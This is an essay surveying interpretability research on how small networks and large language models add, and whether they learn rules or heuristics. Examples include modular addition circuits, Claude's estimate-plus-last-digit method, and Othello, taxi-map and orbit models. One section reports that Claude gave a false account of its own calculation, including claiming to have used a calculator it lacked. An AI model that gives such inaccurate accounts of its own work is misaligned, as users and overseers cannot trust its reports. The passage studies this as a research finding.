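In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and reached a different conclusion. They found that nearly every neuron sorted the rearrangements into a few groups, for instance by which object ends up in a given place. A typical neuron is active only if the combined rearrangement does *not* put, say, object 5 in first place. With 25 such tests, one for each object in each place, the network can identify the answer by elimination.

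The researchers found no sign that the network multiplied matrices, except in one trivial case. They argued that the scores matched the matrix theory only because two rearrangements that share many groups also have similar matrices. Neurons replace negative totals with zero, which loses information that this kind of sorting needs, so their own theory predicted that the network would do better if neurons dropped the minus sign instead. When the researchers made this change, the average loss fell from about two millionths to less than a trillionth.

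In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) then found both accounts incomplete. Each correctly described individual neurons, but neither explained precisely how the neurons work together. Wu and colleagues proposed a third account that combines the earlier observations and specifies how each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are related.

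Wu and colleagues also used a stricter test. If researchers understand a network, they should be able to guarantee its accuracy without trying every input, so Wu and colleagues wrote programs that used each explanation to try to do this. On 100 trained networks, the account by Stander and colleagues never guaranteed accuracy above zero. Wu and colleagues' account guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time it took to check every input. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks, and many of these turned out to work differently from how it describes.

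Wu and colleagues admit that a failed guarantee is weak evidence against an explanation, because the program may have been too conservative. But they also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network to which the sorting account could not apply. The results were in the same direction, so these experiments can appear to confirm the account even where it is false.

The dispute is a reason for some caution about the addition circuit, because the first description of that circuit also rested largely on ablations. But the case for the addition circuit is stronger, because Yip and colleagues set an upper limit on the error of a related addition network using only its weights. The dispute also weakens one of the arguments for a universal method. McCracken and colleagues suggest that their scheme extends to rearrangements because Stander and colleagues found sorting there, but sorting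 explains only part of what those networks do.

### Several circuits that pass the same tests

In these disputes, later researchers found things that earlier ones had missed. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual tests would single out one explanation even if nobody missed anything. They used networks small enough to check every possible explanation.

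One of these networks had two layers of three neurons and computed whether exactly one of its two inputs was on. Méloux and colleagues found 85 different circuits inside it that each computed this perfectly. They also found 25 different accounts of what the parts of those circuits computed, all of which matched the neurons' activity exactly.

The researchers also started from two ready-made procedures for checking whether exactly one of two inputs is on. One checks whether at least one input is on and whether they are not both on. The other checks whether only the first is on or only the second is. To test such a procedure, researchers replace one of the network's internal signals with its value from another input and see whether the output changes as it would if the network followed the procedure. Both procedures passed perfectly, with a combined total of 159 different ways of matching their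 steps to the neurons.

Rival accounts can easily succeed on such a simple task because they only have to get four combinations of inputs right. An account of the addition network has to fit far more. But Méloux and colleagues have shown that an explanation can pass these tests without being the only one.

The problem also affects comparisons between larger networks. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers with about 416 million weights to choose the next step in short logical proofs. They asked whether two networks, one of them with three-quarters of its weights held at zero, used the same circuit. The networks' lists of the ten most important attention heads overlapped a lot, but many heads had tied for a place, and the overlap fell sharply when the ties were broken at random. When they compared groups of connections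 instead, the overlap was low and sometimes close to chance.

They don't conclude that circuits are arbitrary. Some parts of their networks belonged to the circuit for proofs that combine several rules but not to the circuits for the single rules. Removing these parts reduced accuracy on the combined proofs but left accuracy on the single rules largely unchanged, so these parts did something that the others did not.

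### Whether the rule is in the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network that generalises contains an explanation of its own behaviour, consisting of its internal representations and the computations it performs on them. They reject the view that a rule belongs only to the analyst's description, and that a network no more follows the Clock than a falling stone follows a particular way of writing Newton's laws. A researcher's account is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's, so predicting the right outputs is not enough.

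This means that researchers' explanations can be right or wrong. The Clock, for example, implies that the signals reaching the neurons lie on a rim, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues could check that. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that the ideal explanation is unique. This is harder to accept, because the rival accounts that Méloux and colleagues found matched the internal signals too. Better tests might distinguish these accounts, but if no possible intervention could, it is hard to see what would make one of them the network's real procedure.

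The philosopher Martin Davies offered a way to attribute a rule to a system without first settling every detail of its procedure. As Budding explains, Davies wanted a category in 1990 between explicit representation and mere conformity to a rule. A program with "Paris is the capital of France" in its database represents that fact explicitly, while a system merely conforms to a rule if its outputs fit the rule. Davies calls the middle case tacit knowledge. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if a single internal mechanism produces all the cases that the rule covers, or in Davies's words "operates as a causal common factor" in them.

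Suppose a network correctly completes many different sentences about where the Eiffel Tower is. Changing the mechanism behind one answer will change the others if they all depend on it, but not if the network has memorised each sentence separately. Budding cites an experiment in which researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The edited model's answer to a question about walking to the tower mentioned passing the Brandenburg Gate.

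This also answers the philosopher W. V. Quine's objection to Noam Chomsky's claim that speakers tacitly know the rules of grammar. Quine asked how anyone could tell which of the many sets of rules that fit people's speech actually guides it. On Davies's account, the answer depends on what happens when someone interferes with the causes of that speech.

Davies thought neural networks would fail his test. He required all inputs of the same kind to share a feature that sends them through the same mechanism, but a network may represent "coffee" differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that it is enough for a language model to represent similar inputs in similar ways and so process them alike. She finds the evidence that some models have tacit knowledge convincing but preliminary.

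### The addition network before and after

The addition network doesn't need Budding's looser condition. Its embedding turns the symbol for 55 into the same 128 values whatever the other number is, so all sums involving 55 share a feature from the start. The main question is whether the sums have a common cause.

When the network had only memorised its training sums, its answers apparently did not all share a cause, since they did not yet depend on the five frequencies. Some of them may still have shared one. The networks that He and colleagues studied could already do their training sums with the two numbers swapped at this stage. If one mechanism produced the answers to both a sum and its swapped version, those networks tacitly knew that the order of the numbers doesn't matter before they tacitly knew how to add.

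Once the network had generalised, its answers to different sums had a common cause. Each answer can be made from 113 pairs of numbers, and all the pairs that make 13 lead to the same position on the five circles. That is why the ablations damaged its answers in general, whereas a lookup table could lose its entry for 55 + 71 and still get every other sum right.

In between, the network had the rule only to some extent. By Davies's test, it was acquiring the rule while the circuit formed, well before its accuracy on unseen sums rose.

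Under Davies's test, a network has tacit knowledge of modular addition whether it uses the Clock or the Pizza, because in both cases one mechanism produces all the sums. Researchers can therefore apply the test without agreeing on which of the two a network uses. The test may be harder to apply to a language model in which several heuristics contribute to the same answer.

It also gives a partial reply to Kripke's sceptic. Suppose a network adds correctly except that it answers 5 to 55 + 72. The five circles would give 14, so something else in the network must override them for that sum, and researchers could look for it and remove it. But the causes inside a network show what it will do but not what it ought to do, and Kripke argued that a machine malfunctions only relative to what its designer intended. To call the 5 a mistake, one would have to appeal to something else, such as what the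 network's training rewarded.

Even a simple system can also have a rule in Davies's sense. The adapted calculator does, since the same few logic gates produce all its sums. Budding sets aside whether tacit knowledge counts as knowledge, given that a system can have it without any of the concepts needed to state the rule. The addition network has no concept of a number, a circle or a sum, so Davies's test can show at most that its answers come from the rule.

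## How large language models add

Large language models learn to add as a by-product of learning to predict text. They don't get a complete table of sums to practise on, and the weights that add also handle grammar, recipes and computer code. So it isn't obvious that anything like the addition network's circuit would form in them. Four research teams have looked inside such models as they answered short sums without writing out any working. None of the teams found a plain list of stored sums, but they disagree about whether the models learned a rule instead.

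### Two accounts of 36 + 59

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three models, each with six to eight billion weights, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama-3.1-8B got 98 per cent right, GPT-J 80.5 per cent and Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent.

The models arrange numbers roughly in a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase, with larger numbers higher up. The best-fitting helix has a straight line for height and four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A circle's period is how far you count to go round it once, so on the circle with period 10, the number 36 is in the same place as 6, 16 and 26. If the models add as Kantamneni and Tegmark propose, they add the two numbers' angles on each circle, as the addition network does.

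| Period | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum | Possible answers from 0 to 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50 odd numbers |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 20 multiples of 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | 10 numbers ending in 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | 95 |

As in the addition network, using several circles helps to separate neighbouring answers. On the largest circle, 94 and 96 are 3.6 degrees from 95, but on the circle with period 2 they are opposite it. None of the circles can separate 95 from 195, so the model needs the straight line for that. A model could in principle add using only the line, but early results suggest that GPT-J would then be much less accurate, because its positions on the line are too noisy.

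To check that GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers changed the first number in a sum and then restored only the part of the original internal activity that the helix describes. This raised the score of the original answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they restored all the activity at that point. Restoring the part described by a smooth curve with the same number of components but no circles raised the score by only 3.09. Using a helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order made no difference.

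In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two numbers together, neurons in layers 14 to 18 compute the sum's position on the helix, and later layers turn that position into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the angles, though they suspect it uses the angle-addition formulas. They also say the helix may be one of several methods the model uses at once.

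Researchers at Anthropic examined the same kind of sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku without looking for a particular shape. They describe the work in two papers on the company's research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread: *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). They trained a second network to imitate the model using components that are easier to interpret, called features, and then traced which features activate which. For 36 + 59, they found two paths running side by side:

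1. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92.
2. The other path finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5.
3. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The estimate is off by 3, but the answer is still correct because the nearest other numbers ending in 5 are 85 and 105. The method gives the exact answer whenever the estimate is off by less than 5. The estimate also replaces carrying in the schoolbook method. The tens digits, 3 and 5, add up to only 8, but the estimate rules out 85.

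When the researchers suppressed the features for adding 6 and 9, Claude's answers spread over a range of about five numbers. Suppressing the features for the approximate size of the two numbers weakened the estimate but did not affect the last-digit path. So the paths are at least partly separate, and Claude uses both.

Ameisen and colleagues think their two paths are essentially a rough and a precise version of the rotation method. A feature for sums ending in 5, for example, picks out one point on the circle with period 10. But they also found important features that don't correspond to any circle, such as one for numbers beginning with 95. Their imitation of Claude reproduces its internal activity with an average error of about 22 per cent, so they may have missed other paths.

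The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in texts with no plus sign. One is a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the volume's year is 1959 plus 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

### Eight months after June

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B about months, weekdays and hours as well as plain sums. Earlier research had found that the model arranges the months in a circle. Adding on that circle would be convenient because counting past December would lead back to January, just as sums in the addition network start again from 0 at 113.

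The model doesn't do this. It adds ordinary numbers first and converts the total into a month afterwards. Queloz and Beckmann give the example of eight months after June:

1. June counts as 6, so the sum is 8 + 6.
2. The model adds on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On the circle with period 5, the total is in a position that 4, 9, 14 and 19 share. The circle with period 20 separates 14 from the other three.
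3. Later layers turn 14 into February.

Feucht and colleagues tested this by copying internal activity from one question to another. When they copied the relevant part from "six months after August" into a plain sum, the model tended to answer 14, and sometimes 114. More than 60 per cent of the copies from questions about months gave the expected total or exactly 100 more, and none made the model name a month. When they copied from 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model answered February.

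Much of the addition happens in 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of that layer. Switching them off reduced accuracy on plain sums from 95 to 24 per cent. When the researchers kept these 28 and switched off every other neuron in the layer, accuracy was still 86 per cent. The neurons form groups, one for each circle. Two of them track whether the total is odd or even, and switching off only those two made the model more likely to give a neighbouring answer, as we should expect if the small circles sharpen the result.

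These neurons may also perform the multiplication that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. Each neuron in Llama multiplies two signals, whereas the addition network approximated multiplication with neurons that only add. In questions about months, days and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one signal from the starting point and the other from the number added. In plain sums, both signals depend on both numbers, so their separate roles are less clear.

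Nobody has worked out how the model gets from 14 to February. Queloz and Beckmann call this step a modulo 12 operation, but Feucht and colleagues did not analyse it. With up to 24 months to add, the possible totals run from 2 to 36, so a list of 35 entries would be enough for this step.

The model often goes wrong at this step, whatever the method. On questions that added no more than 12 months, it got 82 per cent right, and most of its mistakes came when the answer passed the end of the year. It also did surprisingly badly on explicit modular arithmetic with a modulus of 12. The researchers then copied activity from questions about months that the model had answered wrongly. In 63 per cent of cases, the copied activity produced the correct total, such as 30 for twenty months after October, so the model had added correctly and then named the wrong month.

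Llama distinguishes a total of 2 from a total of 14, which the addition network's circles could not do, so its procedure is in one respect closer to the schoolbook explanation.

### Where the studies conflict

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. They tested the smaller Llama model on numbers up to 1,000.

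For each operation, 200 neurons in each of the last 16 layers were enough to reproduce most of that model's performance. The researchers looked at which problems activated each neuron and sorted the neurons into types. About 91 per cent fitted a type the researchers had defined, such as "the first number is even" or "the result is between 150 and 180". In 226 − 68, a neuron of the second type slightly raises the scores of the numbers in its range, including the right answer, 158. Many such small increases together give 158 the highest score. When all the neurons of one type were switched off, accuracy on the problems that type applied to fell from about 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points.

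Across copies of Pythia saved during training, the heuristics built up gradually, and they already produced most of the correct answers in the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic. There was no sign of a separate method that the heuristics later replaced, so nothing in this model resembled the addition network's switch from memorised answers to a general circuit.

| Study | Models | Problems | What the researchers analysed | Method they found |
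|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 (8B and 70B) | Four operations, numbers up to 1,000 in Llama-3-8B | Individual neurons | Many narrow heuristics |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-3.1-8B | Sums of numbers up to 99 | The arrangement of numbers | Rotation on a helix |
| Ameisen and colleagues, Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Sums of numbers up to 99 | Features in an imitation of the model | An estimate and a last digit |
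| Feucht and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Sums of numbers up to 100, months, weekdays, hours | Where the total appears, then neurons | Shared addition on several circles |

Differences between the models explain little of the conflict, because the studies that disagree most, on heuristics and on the helix, both examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. The range of problems probably explains more. Kantamneni and Tegmark saw a sharp break at 100 in how GPT-J represents numbers, so their helix may not describe three-digit sums. The helix also captured less of what the model used for multiplication and whole-number division than a general statistical summary did.

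Much of the remaining disagreement is over description. For example, a neuron that responds to odd totals is a heuristic on one account and part of a circle with period 2 on the other. Nikankin and colleagues accept that periodic signals help models add, but think they are only part of a larger collection of heuristics. Claude's features for leading digits suggest that they are right.

Feucht and colleagues counted 28 neurons in layer 18 and left every other layer of the model intact, while Nikankin and colleagues counted the 3,200 neurons needed across half of its layers. Both counts could be right if layer 18 computes most of the sum and other layers prepare the numbers and produce the answer. Feucht and colleagues also suspect that they missed some neurons that matter for large numbers.

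It is less clear whether a model uses the same mechanism for every sum. The usual test measures how closely a circuit matches the full model, and Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) show in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* why this can't settle the question. They mixed arithmetic problems with questions about which object is in which box and searched for one circuit that handled both. On a scale where 1 is a full match, the combined circuit scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the boxes. A circuit found from arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, so the combined circuit apparently contained two different mechanisms. Nikankin and colleagues' score of 0.96 for their arithmetic circuits therefore doesn't show that each contains a single mechanism.

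Rai and colleagues also compared circuits for different versions of addition in a Llama-3.1-8B model. In three of the five pairs, each circuit worked on the other's problems, and in the remaining two, only one circuit did. This suggests that the versions share much of the same mechanism, though perhaps not all of it.

### Claude's explanation of its own sum

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to answer 36 + 59 in one word and then to explain briefly how it got 95. Claude said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers traced how Claude had produced 95 in that conversation and found the same two paths as before.

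Claude's reply would be a good explanation of why 36 and 59 make 95. On Hills's list of abilities, that is a real advantage over the addition network, which can't explain anything. But the reply is a false account of how Claude got its answer. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learns to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learns to add through corrections to its weights, which that text doesn't describe.

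Anthropic points out that people, even neuroscientists, don't know all the details of how their own brains work either. Someone who instantly recognises 7 + 8 as 15 might say, wrongly, that they doubled 7 and added 1. But a person who says they carried the 1 usually did, and a teacher can use their explanation to predict which other sums they will get right.

Queloz and Beckmann argue that we can't safely infer that a language model can do a task from its ability to explain it, because separate mechanisms may support explaining and doing. Claude's correct explanation of carrying is therefore weak evidence that it adds reliably, and a wrong sum would be weak evidence that it couldn't explain the rule.

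The mismatch seems to count more against Claude's knowledge of itself than against its understanding of addition. It counts more against that understanding on views that require a person's reasons to guide their answers. The rule that Claude can state didn't produce 95, and Claude didn't report the method that did. Someone with such a view could say that Claude has two parts of understanding but lacks the connection between them.

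Claude's descriptions of its steps are sometimes accurate. When Lindsey and colleagues traced a problem that required the square root of 0.64, Claude's internal activity showed that it really had worked out the square root of 64, as it wrote in its reasoning. On a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, but it appears to have guessed.

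### Whether heuristics can add up to a rule

Someone who thinks the models never learned a rule can point to their mistakes. A correct algorithm would get every sum in its range right, but Llama-3-8B gets some wrong. They can also point out that no single heuristic works for all sums. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that improving the models' mathematical ability may require fundamental changes to how developers train and design them.

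Queloz and Beckmann reply that this kind of argument can commit what they call the heuristic exclusion fallacy. The fallacy is to conclude that an answer doesn't come from a reliable procedure just because it depends partly on a heuristic that would be unreliable alone. Other parts of the model may make up for the heuristic's weakness. In Claude, the estimate alone would give 92 and the last digit alone would leave ten candidates below 100, but together they give 95.

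The schoolbook method supports their reply. It also relies on a memorised table of one-digit sums, yet nobody says that a child who has mastered the method knows no rule. Claude's last-digit path is just as compact. The feature for 6 and 9 works in either order, so 55 such features would cover the last digits of all 10,000 sums.

The reply shows that heuristics can form a reliable procedure, but not that they do so in any given model. If it did, any collection of shortcuts with a good test score would count as a procedure. Queloz and Beckmann describe Llama's shared circuit as "truly general and reliable", which goes beyond the evidence. Feucht and colleagues tested only fairly small totals, and didn't ask about counting backwards or the number of months between two dates.

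A model's mistakes could help distinguish a procedure from a collection of shortcuts. If Claude combines an estimate with an exact last digit, a bad estimate should make its answer wrong by exactly 10, giving 85 or 105 instead of 95. We would have no reason to expect that pattern from unrelated shortcuts.

Nikankin and colleagues looked for the cause of Llama-3-8B's mistakes and found that the problems it got wrong activated more heuristic neurons, on average, than the ones it got right. The model therefore did not seem to lack heuristics for those problems, but the neurons' combined effect in favour of the right answer was slightly weaker. The model may have carried out a sound procedure imprecisely, or its shortcuts may have been poorly balanced, and the result doesn't favour either explanation.

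Ablations are more informative when they show how answers go wrong as well as how often. Both sides would expect accuracy to fall when researchers remove useful neurons. But when removing the odd-and-even neurons leads specifically to answers next to the correct one, this suggests that those neurons have a specific role in a larger procedure.

The best evidence so far that Llama adds by a rule seems to be that it uses the same small group of neurons in different tasks. These neurons contribute to plain sums and to questions about months, weekdays and hours, so they are the kind of common cause that Davies's test requires. A separate set of shortcuts for each subject would not explain why researchers can copy a total from a question about months into a plain sum.

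Long numbers would be a harder test. The schoolbook rule works for numbers of any length, but all four studies used numbers no larger than 1,000. Kantamneni and Tegmark, like Nikankin and colleagues, deliberately chose numbers that their models read as a single token, the basic unit of text for a model. Models that split numbers into separate digits, such as Gemma-2-9B, need further steps to combine the digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark also expect models of different sizes to learn different methods, so newer and larger models may add differently.

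Claude's two-path method would not work for larger numbers without changes. For a total of about 50 million, an estimate within 5 of the right answer would have to be accurate to one part in ten million. To add such numbers reliably without writing out any steps, a model would need to compute more of the digits exactly and keep track of the carries between columns.

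## When a sound circuit exists and the system still fails

For several thousand passes through its training data, the addition network contained a circuit that could add fairly well. The network still got most unseen sums wrong, because weights that stored memorised examples interfered until they shrank. Part of the network understood addition during this period if understanding can belong to a circuit, but not if it can belong only to the whole network.

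Training settled the question in that case by removing the memorised weights. Other networks can permanently keep both a circuit and memorised weights, and people disagree about whether these networks understand anything.

### The board inside the Othello network

In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced a network trained on lists of Othello moves, which uses an internal picture of the board to find legal moves. Later work showed that the network records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white, so the same procedure for finding legal moves can work on every turn.

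A network can also encode the board without using it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that even a one-layer network encodes the board, but that only deeper networks use it to predict moves.

Many neurons in the larger network follow local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that Lin and colleagues had found neurons in layers 4 to 6 that each respond to a board pattern making a particular move legal, and had confirmed by intervening that the network relies on them. It searches for more such neurons by checking how well the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board predict each neuron's activity.

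Othello's rule for placing discs is local, since a player may place a disc wherever it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs against one of the player's own. Neurons that check such lines could together apply the rule correctly, as long as they cover every line that can occur, even though a set of local rules sounds less like understanding than a picture of the whole board does.

How well a network handles unusual games depends heavily on its training data. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared two of Li's networks, one trained on championship games and one on synthetic games. Both did well on the usual tests, which check whether the next move is legal and whether researchers can read the board state from the network. But when two openings led to the same board, the championship network usually failed to treat them alike.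 It also failed immediately when the researchers forced it to play moves other than those it ranked highest, while the synthetic-game network still produced almost perfect games.

### The taxi network and its street map

Vafa and colleagues ran their main experiment on taxi routes in Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They wrote each route as a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions, then trained transformers to predict the next direction. They trained one transformer, with 1.5 billion weights, on 91 million random walks through the city.

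A model trained on New York taxi routes nearly always proposed a legal next turn, but "Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" argues that this test is too easy. It gives the example of a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the whole grid is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

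They therefore took pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection and had the same destination. The same continuations are possible after both routes, but the network's predictions reflected this in only about half of the cases. When they drew the map implied by the network's routes, some streets pointed in impossible directions and others ran over neighbouring streets. They also forced detours by replacing three-quarters of the network's turns, on average, with the legal turn it ranked lowest, and only 51 per cent of its routes were then valid. They concluded that their networks were "very far from recovering the true street map".

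In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside the same network. For 99.6 per cent of the intersections they could test, they could detect the taxi's presence from the network's internal activity at least nine times out of ten. They could also usually predict which intersection the network would represent after a given turn.

To check that the network uses this map, the researchers edited its internal representation of the taxi's position, changing it to a different intersection next to the destination. The network then chose the turn that leads from there to the destination in 93 per cent of 200 test cases, compared with 8 per cent when they inserted randomly chosen intersections instead. They also found a kind of compass that represents the direction of the destination. Without it, the network still made legal turns but rarely reached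 distant destinations.

The failures come from the way the network stores the map. It represents each of about 4,500 intersections as a pattern over the same 1,600 numbers, and most of the differences between these patterns lie in far fewer dimensions, so the patterns overlap. Normally the pattern for the taxi's true position is by far the strongest. On long routes with the destination still far away, it weakens while noise builds up. The pattern for another intersection can then become stronger, and the network makes a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's true position. In about a quarter of the illegal turns, the pattern for the true position was still the strongest, but the other patterns together outweighed it.

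Such situations are rare in the training data. Only 0.1 per cent of training positions came after at least 60 moves with at least 20 still to go, compared with 5.4 per cent in the routes used to produce the strange map. Even then, the network made an illegal turn on only 8.5 per cent of those routes. Intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns, so when the network confuses two of them, its next turn is usually still legal.

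As a final check, Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the true position after every move. The share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and success on their version of the detour test rose from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent. More than a quarter of the detour routes still failed, so either the repair was imperfect or something else also goes wrong.

The researchers did not find a good map in every taxi network. The next table compares the networks trained on the shortest routes with the one trained on random walks.

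| Training routes | Intersections identified reliably | Streets recovered | Long routes without an illegal turn | Success with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 23.5% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Shortest routes with random variation | 17.1% | 12.2% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 91.5% | 63.1% |

The network in the top row found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time when nobody interfered. A passenger would have had good reason to prefer it, even though its map was poor.

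The two teams disagree less than it seems. Vafa and colleagues count a network as having recovered the map only if it can produce all the valid routes and no others, so a network that makes illegal turns fails regardless of what it represents internally. But the re-analysis shows that one can't infer a faulty internal map from faulty routes. A taxi driver who knows every street but loses track of where the car is on long trips would make similar mistakes.

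### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers asked whether a network that predicts the motion of planets has learned Newton's law of gravity or, like Kepler, only the shape of the orbits. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions.

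They then trained it further to give the force on a planet, and looked for a formula that matched its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to

m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)). This formula doesn't contain the distance, so moving a planet twice as far from its sun would leave the force unchanged, when it should fall to a quarter. The same search found the correct law when they applied it to a model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities.

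Vafa and colleagues concluded that the transformer behaves as if it had separate rules of thumb for different tasks. They got a related result in Othello when they trained networks further to output the whole board. The output boards often contained mistakes but frequently allowed the same legal moves as the true board. Vafa and colleagues take this as a sign that a network has recovered only as much of the board as it needs. Beckmann and colleagues found both an accurate map and similar grouping by legal moves in the taxi network, so such grouping doesn't show that a map is missing.

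One explanation for the orbit result is how the network's data was encoded. The researchers had divided each axis of space into 7,000 strips and given each strip its own arbitrary symbol. As in the addition network, nothing in the input showed which symbols were neighbours. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found in *From Kepler to Newton* that the network had learned the order of the strips only roughly and represented a circular orbit as a blurred cloud of points. They argue that a network can't work out a force that depends on distance without representing position accurately.

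Researchers trained new networks that received positions as ordinary numbers, with some noise added to make the predictions more stable. What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, the researchers could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost exactly from the internal activity, but the force less exactly. With only two, they could read the force almost exactly, but the ellipse less exactly. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they show where a planet is and how fast it is moving.

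The networks that could use more positions made better long-range predictions. The task doesn't reward a network for finding Newton's law when an ellipse predicts the orbit better. A network that fits ellipses may therefore have a sound procedure for predicting orbits but not for answering questions about force.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) object in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the test can destroy what researchers are looking for. When a network is trained to report forces, its weights change. When they repeated the orbit experiment, the network stopped using changing quantities such as speed and distance and relied on constants such as mass. That would fit the formula that contains only a mass. Across their experiments, simple readouts from unchanged networks could track physical quantities with a correlation above 0.90, but further training could lower the correlation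 to about 0.05.

This weakens the case that the original network contained nothing like gravity, but it doesn't show that the network used a force to predict orbits. Researchers can read information from a network that the network doesn't use, as they did with the one-layer Othello network. A stronger test would be to change the internal value for the force and see whether the predicted path bends accordingly.

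### A valid argument and a bad rhyme

A language model can contain a sound procedure that other parts of the model outweigh. Queloz and Beckmann describe research by Kim, Valentino and Freitas, and later by Valentino and others, that found a circuit for judging syllogisms by their logical form. If all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions, then some apples are institutions, but the model is less likely to accept this argument than an equally valid one concluding that apples are fruits. Circuits that respond to the content of the sentences interfere with the circuit that checks logical form.

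In one experiment, language models made mistakes in balancing brackets because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones. When researchers amplified the reliable mechanisms already in the weights, accuracy rose from about zero to nearly 100 per cent.

People also find arguments more convincing when they believe the conclusion. A logic student who rejects the argument about apples has made a mistake, but a teacher wouldn't usually conclude that the student understands no logic. The teacher would expect the student to see the mistake when someone points it out.

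The example Mancoridis and colleagues published in 2025 is stranger because the model could detect its own mistake. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, and it correctly answered that the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. They then asked it to complete a poem whose first line ended in "out", and it ended the third line with "soft". When they asked whether the two words rhyme, it answered that they don't.

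### Illusion, fracture or poor control

Mancoridis and colleagues call this "Potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that a Russian minister is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great. In their view, the correct explanation creates an illusion of understanding. This reading is strong because it reflects why people ask for explanations. A person who can explain the rhyme scheme can nearly always follow it, but GPT-4o explained it and then failed to follow it, much as Claude's account of its own sum didn't match how it did the sum.

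GPT-4o explained the rule and recognised that the words break it, but didn't combine these abilities when it wrote the poem. The example therefore doesn't show that its understanding is an illusion, which would mean there was nothing behind the appearance.

Freeborn thinks that deep learning systems often have real but fractured understanding. They tend to represent a subject in terms that don't match its natural variables, they don't explicitly derive their answers from deeper principles, and they unify different cases only weakly. Their abilities consist largely of fragments that each work over a limited range. This would explain why people who see a model's successes disagree so strongly with people who see its failures about whether it understands.

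The orbit network fits this description well if Vafa and colleagues are right that it uses different rules for different samples. The taxi network trained on random walks fits it less well, because it had one map of the whole city and its mistakes came from failing to track its position on that map.

Queloz and Beckmann object to the word "fractured" because it suggests that a model has lost a unity it should have had. They compare a language model to a jury in which new members arrive every day and work from the notes earlier members left on a table. Some notes are expert and others poor, and nobody is in charge, but the jury still has to deliver a single verdict. A bad verdict could mean that nobody knew the answer, or that an expert stayed silent, used the wrong facts, lost the vote or ran out of time.

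This comparison is useful because each kind of failure needs a different remedy.

| Case | What researchers found inside | Why the system fails |
|---|---|---|
| Addition network during circuit formation | A growing circuit for addition | Memorised weights outweigh it |
| One-layer Othello network | A readable board | It doesn't use the board to predict moves |
| Taxi network trained on random walks | An accurate street map | It loses track of its position |
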